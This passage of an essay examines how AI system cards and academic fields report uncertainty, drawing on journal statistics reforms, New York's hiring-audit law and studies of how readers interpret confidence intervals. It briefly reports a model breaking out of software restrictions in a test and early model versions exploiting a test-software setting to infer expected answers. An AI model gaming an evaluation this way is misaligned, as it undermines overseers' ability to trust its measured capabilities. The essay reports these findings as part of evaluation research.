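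The thresholds for the other three tests are less certain than any of the scores. OpenAI calls them preliminary and difficult to set, and it based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

The card does give 95% intervals elsewhere, next to rates of resistance to jailbreaks and in a chart of how well the model solves mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also says that a decline in how safely the model handles hateful images is "not statistically significant", but the text doesn't give the size of the decline or an interval for it. OpenAI evidently knows how to calculate these statistics, so the gaps look more like inconsistent practice than a lack of skill.

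The cybersecurity results are similarly mixed. In an internal test of escaping from software restrictions, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke through 1. The exact 95% intervals are about 24% to 68% for Astra and 0.1% to 23% for Sol, so the improvement is clear even though the test is small. In another test, OpenAI found that the public grader it had used for its previous card couldn't reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited. It added a second model to check the results and explained why, but the text gives no error rate for either version of the grader.

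OpenAI is more forthcoming about flaws that an interval wouldn't cover. It says that Astra's perfect score on one hacking benchmark may be inflated, because the model had sometimes learned about the old vulnerabilities in training. It also reports that in a protein test it is retiring, early versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect. Less than three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected its scores on a medical benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly. These admissions probably help a careful reader more than another set of intervals would.

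### Benchmark papers and hiring studies

Developers borrow many of their tests and habits from academic research, which often leaves out uncertainty too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that statistical testing was rare. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation that cites the review.

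The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't measure what developers do. It also covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, not just safety tests. Still, it makes the omissions in system cards less surprising, because a developer who adopts a published benchmark will often find no interval in the original paper to copy.

Research on hiring software has a similar record. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 sets of results from academic studies of whether hiring software treats groups of applicants fairly. Twenty-one contained only point estimates. Four of the other seven included a measure of variability with every result, and only one of those four used confidence intervals.

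The same researchers then reanalysed a study of language models that rank job applicants. They compared the rates at which one model selected white and Black men, and called a result unfair if the lower rate was less than 80% of the higher one. By that measure, the rankings were unfair in 55.4% of cases, with a 95% interval of 54.1% to 56.7%. When they lowered the cut-off to two thirds, another common choice, the figure fell to 20.7%. The interval is narrow because there was plenty of data, but the result still depends mostly on the cut-off.

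### Did the rules make a difference?

OpenAI changed its virology reporting between the o3 card in April 2025 and the Astra card in September 2026. It switched from the easier question format, which had hidden o3's progress, to the one SecureBio recommends. It also published the score that would count as worrying on each biological test. Reed and colleagues had noted in 2025 that OpenAI set such thresholds internally, and had encouraged it to share them more openly.

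Both changes help readers, but neither is good evidence that the rules worked. OpenAI could have adopted the new format on SecureBio's advice, without any legal pressure. The thresholds might be a response to the EU Code, STREAM, OpenAI's own policy or criticism from outside researchers. STREAM appeared in the same month that the EU duties began, so their effects are especially hard to separate.

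Reporting may also have been improving anyway. Reed and colleagues' overall impression in 2025 was that system cards had become more detailed. The models also changed. Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it came out weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company. Those circumstances would give any developer a lot more to explain.

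A lack of change in public cards wouldn't prove that the rules had failed. Under the EU Code, a developer could put every interval and task score in its confidential Model Report and still publish percentages alone, as before. SB 53 applies to public documents but doesn't specify any statistics, so we have little reason to expect it to produce more intervals.

To isolate a rule's effect, researchers could score several cards that each developer published before and after the rule came into force, preferably with assessors who didn't help write the scoring standard. They would also need to compare these with cards from developers the rule doesn't cover. SB 53 requires only large developers to publish assessment results, so smaller ones might serve as the comparison group. But few smaller developers build comparable models, and they may copy the larger ones' reporting practices.

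Comparing different kinds of disclosure within each card might work better. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't require confidence intervals. If developers began to write more about outside evaluators but reported intervals no more often, a general trend towards openness would be a less likely explanation. The Astra card describes tests by SecureBio and by Irregular, a security company, in some detail. But the Claude 4 card already had about two pages on external evaluations in May 2025, seven months before the law took effect.

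## Where statistics were already mandated, did interpretation change or only the form?

When medical and psychology journals required confidence intervals, many more authors reported them, but few used them in their conclusions. New York City requires audits of hiring software but has had trouble getting employers to publish the figures at all. Only the New York evidence concerns AI, and it is about fairness in hiring, not dangerous capabilities.

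### Confidence intervals in medical journals

In the early 1980s, many medical researchers judged their results by p values alone. A p value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p value is below 0.05. Critics thought relying on p values alone reduced research to yes-or-no verdicts and hid how large the effects were.

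Kenneth Rothman, an epidemiologist, became an assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1984. When he asked authors to revise a paper, he told them to remove every reference to significance testing. In 1990 he founded the journal *Epidemiology*, whose policy was not to publish significance tests.

Fiona Fidler and colleagues later examined 594 articles that the first journal published between 1982 and 2000, and 110 that *Epidemiology* published in 1990 and 2000. *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?* (Fidler, 2006) reports the results. In the first journal, the share of articles that relied only on p values fell from 63% to about 5%, and the share with a confidence interval rose from 10% to 54%. Most of that change had happened by 1986. In *Epidemiology*, over 90% of the articles from 2000 had confidence intervals and none had a p value.

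Yet very few authors referred to their intervals when they discussed the results. Suppose a study finds that workers exposed to a solvent develop a disease 1.4 times as often as other workers, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.2. If the authors report the interval but conclude that the solvent has no effect, they have met Rothman's requirement, even though their data are also compatible with a doubling of the risk.

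Some authors may have obeyed Rothman in an even less useful way, by deleting their significance tests and putting nothing in their place. The share of articles that neither gave an interval nor relied on p values alone rose from about 27% before he arrived to about 40% afterwards. The journal might also have started to publish more descriptive articles that needed no test.

Fidler's team had no comparison journal, and other medical journals, including the *British Medical Journal*, made similar reforms in the mid-1980s. But the change was so large and fast, and Rothman's letters so direct, that his policy was probably the main cause. Authors also got practical help from Martin Gardner and Douglas Altman, who noticed that most statistics textbooks didn't explain how to calculate confidence intervals and wrote one that did, with software included.

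Confidence intervals eventually became normal in medicine. Fidler reports that around 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals included them in 2003. The Association for Psychological Science's *There's Life Beyond .05* reports that interpretation changed much less, and that medical researchers still usually base their conclusions on statistical significance. Some people had objected to the reforms from the start. *Methods of Reporting Statistical Results from Medical Research Studies*, a review of the debate, calls it coercive for editors to impose a single approach and doubts that a policy change alone would end statistical errors.

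### Psychology journals

Geoffrey Loftus, who edited *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997, strongly encouraged authors to avoid significance tests and to publish graphs with error bars, which show the uncertainty around an average. *Reform of statistical inference in psychology* (Finch, Cumming and colleagues, 2004) examined 696 of the journal's articles from before, during and after his editorship. Use of graphs with error bars rose to 47% under Loftus and declined after he left. Authors rarely used the bars to interpret their results, and nearly all still tested for significance.

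In January 2014, new guidelines at *Psychological Science* recommended effect sizes and confidence intervals. In *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics*, Giofrè, Cumming and colleagues (2017) compared 726 articles from the journal with 351 from the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, whose instructions to authors didn't change. All the articles were from 2013 to 2015. Giofrè, Boedker and colleagues (2022) added 1,319 articles from 2016 to 2020 in a follow-up with the same main title.

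| Share of articles that | *Psychological Science*: 2013 | 2015 | 2020 | Comparison journal: 2013 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| report a confidence interval | 28% | 70% | 76% | 26% | 52% | 55% |
| interpret a confidence interval | 2% | 6% | 7% | 9% | 3% | 6% |
| interpret an effect size | 9% | 17% | 61% | 25% | 17% | 48% |
| report a p value | 99% | 96% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

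Between 2013 and 2015, the share of articles with an interval rose by 42 percentage points in *Psychological Science* and by 26 points in the comparison journal. If both journals would have seen the same rise without the new guidelines, the guidelines account for about 16 points. The true effect could be larger, because psychologists who read the guidelines may have started reporting intervals in other journals too. It could also be smaller if the two journals attracted different kinds of authors. The researchers call their study correlational.

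The same study also shows why looking at a single journal, or a single AI developer, before and after a rule can mislead. After *Psychological Science* began asking authors how they had chosen their sample size, the share who explained it rose from 5% to 43%. But the share also rose from 7% to 48% in the comparison journal, which had issued no new instructions, so the instructions may not have caused the increase at *Psychological Science*.

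An article counted as interpreting an interval if it explicitly referred to the interval when discussing the results, for instance by commenting on its width or comparing it with another interval. Even by this low standard, only 7% of articles in *Psychological Science* interpreted an interval in 2020, or about 9% of those that reported one. This result is more believable because Geoff Cumming, a co-author of both studies, had also written the tutorial that the journal recommended to its authors, so he had every reason to hope for a better one.

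Interpretation of effect sizes did increase, which is the best sign in these studies that the way authors discuss results can change. But it also increased in the comparison journal, and the researchers warn that their coding was lenient. They counted any article that called a difference "strong" or "small", which an author can do without much thought. Authors may also find it easier to discuss the size of an effect than their uncertainty about it.

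### Intervals as yes-or-no tests

*Confidence Intervals Don't Change How We Think about Data* (Simonsohn, 2014) examines what researchers do when they have confidence intervals instead of p values. Psychologists use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an effect runs through an intermediate cause. For example, a film might make people behave aggressively by first making them angry. The standard software reports a confidence interval and no p value, so its users get an interval whether or not they want one.

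Simonsohn examined the ten most recent articles in a leading psychology journal that cited the paper behind the software. All ten used the interval only to check whether it included zero. None discussed the size of the effect or the precision of the estimate, and one concluded that there was no mediation because the interval included zero, although the interval also included large effects. The sample is small and informal, but the results agree with those of the larger studies.

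Simonsohn thinks intervals could even make interpretation worse. A reader who checks only whether an interval excludes zero treats p values of 0.0002 and 0.049 alike, although the first is much stronger evidence against zero.

Simonsohn blames the questions psychologists ask, not the statistics they report. Few theories in psychology predict how large an effect should be, so a researcher who learns that an effect lies between 2 and 9 units has nothing to compare it with. He advises first persuading researchers that size and precision matter, and only then changing the statistics. An AI developer whose safety policy has a numerical threshold already needs to know how large a result is, so psychology may be too pessimistic a guide to AI, at least for evaluations with thresholds.

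### A journal without inferential statistics

*Basic and Applied Social Psychology* went much further than the other journals. In 2015 its editors banned inferential statistics, including both p values and confidence intervals. Authors could still describe their data, for instance with averages, but they could not calculate how far chance might explain a difference.

*Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology* (Fricker, Burke and colleagues, 2019) examined all 31 articles that the journal published in 2016, the first full year after the ban. It found several cases in which authors claimed more than their data would have supported if they had considered statistical significance. Most readers could not have noticed, because the articles didn't include the necessary information.

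This supports required statistics more directly than the other reforms do. Authors rarely discuss their intervals, but a published interval still lets a sceptical reader spot an overstated claim. But the evidence covers only a single year after the ban, so it can't show whether authors overstated their results less often before it. The assessors also judged results by significance, and the editors had banned significance tests because they considered them a poor standard.

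System cards can leave readers in the same position, as OpenAI's did when it called a decline "not statistically significant" without giving its size.

### Medicine's checklist for trials

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Many medical journals now endorse it. The checklist covers much more than statistics. Researchers are expected to explain how they chose the sample size and assigned patients, and to report an effect size with a measure of its precision.

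In a 2012 review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, Lucy Turner and colleagues found 50 evaluations of the CONSORT checklist, covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed the checklist were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of those differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' strict 1% level.

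The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which keeps the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, a doctor can steer sicker patients away from the new drug and make the drug look better than it is. In endorsing journals, 45% of reports described the concealment adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. Reports in endorsing journals were also better at describing how researchers had chosen the sample size and produced the random sequence.

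These comparisons are weak evidence that the checklist caused the improvement. None of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, and fewer than one in ten adjusted for other differences between the journals. A journal with careful editors is probably more likely both to endorse a checklist and to publish complete reports. But many endorsing journals only mentioned CONSORT in their instructions to authors, so enforcing the checklist might have a larger effect.

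The review measured how completely trials were reported, so it can't show whether doctors drew better conclusions from them. But allocation concealment and random assignment protect against bias, which a confidence interval doesn't account for. A reader who learns that a trial lacked these protections can discount its results, however narrow the interval. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be reporting how the testers elicited the model's abilities and whether its safeguards were on.

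### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent from AI. It bars employers in the city from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

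The main statistic is the impact ratio, the rate at which the software selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 44 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.44/0.50, or 0.88. Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

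American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although the employer might be breaking others.

The law also requires no measure of uncertainty. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list the statistics that an audit must contain at a minimum: selection rates, scoring rates, median scores and impact ratios. An impact ratio of 0.88 seems well above 0.8, but with 100 applicants in each group its 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.18. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.80 and 0.97. The ratio is an exact record of how last year's applicants fared, but the interval matters to anyone, including a job seeker, who wants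 to know how the software will treat the next ones. Many audits include the number of applicants, so a statistician could work out the interval, but few job seekers could.

To deal with small samples, the city let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. A percentage is a strange cut-off because the uncertainty depends on how many people are in the group. An audit of 100,000 applicants may leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise ratio, while an audit of 1,000 must include a group of 20. If the software selected 9 of those 20 and half of a comparison group of 500, the ratio would be 0.9, with an interval from about 0.55 to 1.47. A requirement to report intervals would have let auditors include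 every group and still warn readers about the small ones.

Such a requirement would not fix other errors. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits and found that, after accounting for applicants whose sex or race was unknown, many of the tools could be violating the four-fifths rule. For software that scores applicants, the law has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue that this can miss bias elsewhere in the scores. Suppose equal shares of 500 men and 500 women score above the median, but the top 100 consists of 60 men and 40 women. The published ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 100, women are interviewed at 0.67 times the rate of men.

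### Few audits and even fewer bad ones

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits. The students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Most of the sample came from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of jobs.

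The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have judged that the law doesn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

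Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors in a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search. A reader who averaged the published ratios would probably think hiring software is fairer than it is, even if every auditor had done the arithmetic correctly.

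Employers have a strong reason not to publish. A ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, whereas the city's fines for not publishing are at most $1,500 a day for each violation. Lawyers may well advise employers that breaking the city's law is a smaller financial risk than publishing.

According to Wright and colleagues, none of the published reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply, and the law doesn't require auditors to explain even that a lower impact ratio means a larger disparity. Applicants also had no figures for human recruiters, who might be more biased than the software. Early press coverage also overstated the law. Gerchick and colleagues quote news reports that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", which an impact ratio can't do.

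In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective" and criticised its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's guide for companies, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department struggled most when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's own summary, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025).

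The law may still have changed some decisions. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers consider whether they need the software. This effect doesn't depend on job seekers reading the audits. It may not reduce discrimination, though, because the company's human recruiters could discriminate more than the software would.

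### Which of the four steps changed

| Reform | Reported | Calculated correctly | Understood | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothman's policies in two medical journals | Intervals rose from 10% to 54% in one journal and passed 90% in the other | No evidence | No evidence | Very few authors discussed their intervals |
| *Memory & Cognition* | Graphs with error bars rose to 47%, then declined | No evidence | No evidence | Authors rarely used the bars |
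| *Psychological Science* | Intervals rose from 28% to 70% in two years | No evidence | No evidence | 7% of articles interpreted an interval in 2020 |
| Ban on inferential statistics | The ban removed them | Not applicable | Readers had too little information to spot overstatement | Some authors overstated their results |
| CONSORT | Reports were more complete in endorsing journals | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
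| Local Law 144 | 18 of 391 employers published an audit | Missing data could reverse some results | Reports explained too little; nobody tested job seekers | One employer avoided the software in New York |

The empty cells matter for the sceptics' case because researchers who count what authors write can see whether an author used an interval, but not whether the author understood it. A psychologist may know what a wide interval means and leave it out of the discussion because it weakens the paper. Training would not change this behaviour, but a demanding reviewer might. Experiments on readers can distinguish misunderstanding from a lack of candour.

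Even when an author ignores an interval, other researchers can use it to combine several small studies into a more precise estimate, or to check a claim that looks too confident. They also gained better access to the underlying data, which they need to repeat a calculation. In *Psychological Science*, the share of articles that made their data available, or said how to get them, rose from 3% in 2013 to 80% in 2020. The journal awarded a badge for open data. The comparison journal, which had no badges, reached 55%.

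### Editors and regulators

Supporters of required statistics can object that journals are a poor guide to regulation. An editor usually stops dealing with an author once the article appears, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand more information from a developer, fine it for misleading answers and test the model itself. Authors may have ignored their intervals because nobody asked about them, but a developer would have to answer the Office's questions.

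But Rothman could reject a paper, which may be worse for an academic than a modest fine is for a company. He told authors to change the statistics in their articles, and they largely did. Neither his letter nor the 2014 guidelines of *Psychological Science*, as quoted in these studies, told authors to explain what an interval meant for their conclusion. Giofrè and colleagues suggest that many authors do the bare minimum that guidelines ask for. If so, the journal reforms show that people report the statistics a rule names and do no more. Telling authors to interpret the interval might lead them to do so, or to copy a stock sentence from one article to the next.

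New York had the power to fine employers and still got less reporting than the journals did. Some of the reasons don't apply to the most advanced AI models, because few companies build them, the AI Office knows who those companies are, and a signatory to the EU Code of Practice can't quietly decide that its leading model is outside the rules. The fear of lawsuits probably does apply to anything a developer publishes, because a wide interval that extends past a danger threshold could help someone sue the company. A confidential Model Report carries less of that risk. Weak enforcement could happen anywhere. The city department reviewed some employers' audits and, if the Comptroller is right, misjudged them.

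A regulator also has a decision to make, unlike most readers of a psychology article, and that difference may matter more than the power to impose fines. No research on these reforms has tracked what a company did after an official questioned a wide interval, so the supporters' objection is plausible but untested. A regulator might copy the psychologists' habit and ask only whether the interval includes the threshold. Simonsohn is right that this wastes much of the information in an interval, but in the earlier hacking example, even that crude check would have stopped the committee from approving the release without comment.

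## Do readers understand the statistics when they are reported?

In experiments, trained researchers often misread confidence intervals, and members of the public gave little attention to how wide a range was. Readers do better when someone picks out the few figures relevant to their decision and puts them side by side. None of the experiments used AI safety results, and most come from medicine and psychology.

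### What researchers make of a confidence interval

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people with statistical training interpret these statistics. It found misreadings in every group, from students to professional statisticians, and experience did not reliably reduce them.

In one of those studies, Belia and colleagues (2005) asked 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to position error bars around two averages so that the difference between them was statistically significant. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) reports that most did not understand how overlap between the bars relates to significance. Readers of system cards could easily make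 the same mistake. In the earlier example with 500 prompts per model, the two intervals overlapped even though the rise in harmful answers was significant.

Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) asked almost 600 Dutch psychology students and researchers which of six statements followed from a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average. None did, but only about 2% of respondents rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.04). Other researchers put similar questions to 1,479 Chinese scientists, and more than 90% accepted at least one false statement.

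Miller and Ulrich objected that the questions were ambiguous. One of the six statements was that there is a 95% probability that the true average lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Strictly, the 95% is how often, in the long run, the method produces an interval that contains the true average, not the probability for any single interval. But if a reader knows nothing else about this interval, it seems natural to say that it has a 95% chance of containing the true average. Respondents who understood the statement this way would not have misunderstood much.

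*Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) is the survey team's reply, and part of it is theoretical. An interval from a sample of ten people can be wide because those ten happened to vary more than people usually do, and wide intervals contain the true average more often than narrow ones. In the paper's example, an analyst who learned that the sample had overstated the normal variation by 40% would know that 99.8% of such intervals contain the true average. The same interval then has two "probabilities", depending on which group of intervals the analyst compares it with.

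The other part of their answer comes from the responses and is more convincing. If respondents had reasoned as Miller and Ulrich suggest, they would have accepted the first five statements and rejected the sixth. Only 7 of the 151 respondents who were not students did so. The sixth statement was that the true average would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of repeated experiments. This makes no sense, because the true average doesn't change from one experiment to the next, but 63% accepted it.

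Their answers were also inconsistent. If there is a 95% probability that the average lies between 0.1 and 0.4, there must be at least a 95% probability that it is above zero, but only about half of those who accepted the first claim accepted the second.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argued that a survey with no correct statement may push people into accepting false ones. They repeated the survey, adding two statements they considered correct. Lytsy and colleagues reject at least one of these, a statement that gives the interval a 95% probability of containing the true value. Specialists still disagree about the right answer, so anyone who writes an official explanation of confidence intervals for AI reports will have to choose between their interpretations.

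The choice may not matter much in practice. In the earlier hacking example, where a model completed 6 of 50 tasks, the confidence interval ran from 6% to 24%. A Bayesian calculation that treats every rate as equally likely beforehand also gives about 6% to 24%, and under that assumption the range has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. A committee that made the best-known mistake in the survey would therefore reach the same decision as one that didn't. Reading the interval as a promise that the model is safe, as the journalist in that example did, would do far more harm.

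### Intervals against p values

Confidence intervals might still be better than p values, even if readers understand them imperfectly. Lytsy and colleagues describe studies in which Fiona Fidler showed Australian students results that were not statistically significant. When the results came as significance tests, 39% of the students concluded that there was no effect, compared with 13% when they came as confidence intervals. In a safety evaluation, treating a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect could be the most serious mistake.

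Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on how readers use confidence intervals. Coulson and colleagues showed 330 published researchers two studies with similar results, only one of which was statistically significant. Of the researchers who saw confidence intervals, 95% of those who didn't mention significance in their answers recognised that the results were similar, compared with 40% of those who turned the intervals into significance tests. The first group may have been better statisticians, so the gap doesn't prove that readers would do better if they stopped using intervals as significance tests.

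A smaller study of 66 doctoral students found a similar pattern. The students made fewer errors with intervals than with p values, but their confidence dropped sharply at the border of significance more often with intervals. This second result was unexpected, but it is consistent with Simonsohn's finding that psychologists used intervals only to check whether they included zero.

Reporting more statistics doesn't guarantee better understanding either. *Not a panacea* gave 121 medical students invented abstracts of medical studies. Some abstracts reported only the sample size and a p value, some added averages and standard deviations, and some also added a standard measure of effect size. The additional statistics were not a cure-all for the students' misconceptions.

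### Two kinds of spread

A confidence interval around an average can be narrow even when individual results vary enormously. Hofman and colleagues tested whether readers notice this by inventing a game in which players slide boulders across ice. An ordinary boulder travels 100 metres on average and a special one 104 metres. Individual slides vary a great deal, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 15.3 metres for both boulders. The standard error, which measures how precisely the researchers know the average, is much smaller. For 1,000 slides, it is:

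standard error = standard deviation / √n = 15.3 / √1000 ≈ 0.48 metres

The 95% confidence interval for the special boulder's average distance runs from about 103 to 105 metres. The 95% prediction interval, the range where individual slides are likely to land, runs from about 74 to 134 metres. Testing more slides narrows the confidence interval but not the prediction interval. The special boulder slides farther than the ordinary one only 57% of the time, because distances vary from slide to slide by much more than the four-metre difference between the averages.

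Hofman and colleagues recruited members of the American public online and showed each of them one type of interval. They analysed the answers of the 1,743 people who passed an attention check. On average, people who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. They were also willing to pay 80 units of the game's currency to rent it, compared with 50, although its advantage was worth only 17.5. When the captions described both kinds of interval, the gap between what the two groups would pay shrank from 30 units to 18.

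A second experiment, with 1,830 people, included a much better boulder, which won 76% of the time. People who saw confidence intervals rated its chance of winning only 3 percentage points higher than the weaker boulder's. Those who saw prediction intervals rated it 10 points higher and came close to the correct figure. Confidence intervals therefore made the small advantage look large and hard to distinguish from a truly large one.

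Expertise doesn't seem to prevent readers from misunderstanding reported statistics. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) report three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. They found that showing only the uncertainty of an average can cause sizeable misperceptions.

Showing averages can also distract readers. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared four ways of drawing uncertainty, each with and without a mark for the average. The marks slightly biased people's estimates and decisions, apparently because readers used the distance between averages to judge effect size.

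In AI safety, the two kinds of spread matter most for uplift studies. Suppose novices average 40 points on a laboratory test without a model and 44 with one, and individual scores vary as much as the boulder slides did. With 1,000 people in each group, the confidence intervals would be narrow and the model would appear to help reliably. But a novice with the model would outscore one without it only 57% of the time.

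The danger may still come from the few people who do best. If it takes 70 points to carry out the work, and scores follow a bell curve, the share of novices who reach that level rises from about 2.5% to 4.5%. A reader who sees only the averages and their confidence intervals could overestimate how much the model helps a typical novice and still miss that the share who can do the work has nearly doubled. A statistician could work out both if the standard deviation were also reported. Rates of harmful answers don't need a standard deviation, because each answer is either harmful or not, so the rate already describes individual outcomes.

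Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of *Nature Methods* articles from 2012 in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% were unspecified. In the boulder example, the standard deviation is about 32 times the standard error, so readers can't reliably interpret an unlabelled bar.

### Nine out of ten harmful answers

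Grader error rates confuse readers in another way, because each rate is a percentage of a different group. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of the harmful answers and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones, so a flagged answer has about a 15% chance of being harmful. Many people would be tempted to say 90%.

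Natural frequencies present the same facts as counts from a single starting group. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 are harmful, and the grader flags 9 of them. The other 990 are harmless, and it flags about 50 of those. So only 9 of the 59 flagged answers are harmful, or about 15%. A reader who starts from the percentages needs a formula to reach the same answer:

share of flagged answers that are harmful = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

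The counts make the problem easier because they show how rare harmful answers are and spare the reader the multiplication. Hofman and colleagues cite experiments in which people made better judgements with frequencies such as "1 out of 10" than with percentages, including in this kind of reasoning and in assessing health risks. Their second experiment included animations of individual slides, so that viewers could count how often each boulder won. Viewers made about as good estimates from the animations as from prediction intervals, so counting isn't the only thing that helps.

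The advantage of counts over percentages probably shrinks when readers don't have to combine several numbers. "15 of 100 answers were harmful" and "15% of answers were harmful" are almost equally easy to understand, although the first also gives the size of the test if those are the actual counts. The counts also have to start from the right group. Testers write many of their prompts to provoke harmful answers, so harmful answers will be far more common in the test than in everyday use, and a flagged answer is more likely to be truly harmful in the test than in ordinary traffic.

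### A standard box for drug facts

The best evidence for a prescribed format comes from research on medicines. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the Drug Facts Box, a one-page table that puts figures for a drug's benefits next to figures for its harms. With Gilbert Welch, they tested it on the public in randomised trials published in 2009.

*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, an article that Woloshin co-wrote, reports that people who received the box understood more and made better-informed treatment choices than people who received standard drug information. One example in the article is a box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box shows that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and it gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding. A patient can see from this that the drug's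 risks outweigh its benefits without understanding confidence intervals.

Woloshin has an interest in the success of his own design, and the wider evidence is positive but limited. According to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension*, a guideline on health information could include only two randomised trials of such boxes. Both showed benefits, but they were small, so the guideline made no clear recommendation. *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects* compared drug facts boxes with standard leaflets in a randomised survey and found that the boxes improved understanding of side effects.

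A more recent trial, *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, shows that an official document can be easy to read and still communicate badly. Researchers gave 311 women one of three texts about mifepristone, a drug used for abortions. One text came from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one came from a vendor, and the third was new and focused on what people need to know to decide. The women found the FDA's text and the new one equally readable, but those who read the new one scored higher on comprehension (6.34 compared with 5.40). The gap is slightly more than one standard deviation of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a reader of the new text would outscore a reader of the FDA's nearly four times in five.

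The improvement was similar among women with less formal education, so the new text didn't only help those who were already good with documents. But the three texts differed in both content and layout, so the trial can't show whether the content or the layout caused the improvement. A regulator who copied the layout and let each company choose the content might see no improvement.

### The sentence around the number

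Rules about statistics usually let developers describe results in their own words. For the test in which harmful answers rose from 10% to 15% on 200 prompts, a developer could write either "We found no significant increase in harmful answers" or "Harmful answers rose by half, although the test was too small to be sure," and both would fit the figures.

Medical researchers call a write-up that is more favourable than the results justify "spin". Boutron and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned cancer researchers to read abstracts of clinical trials with or without spin. Those who read the abstracts with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35), according to the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*. The effect is therefore probably real but might be tiny.

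The same readers rated the trials with spin as less rigorous. They seem to have sensed a problem with the evidence but still thought better of the treatment. This is worrying for AI safety reports, because technically trained readers may also be swayed by the developer's description even when they have the numbers.

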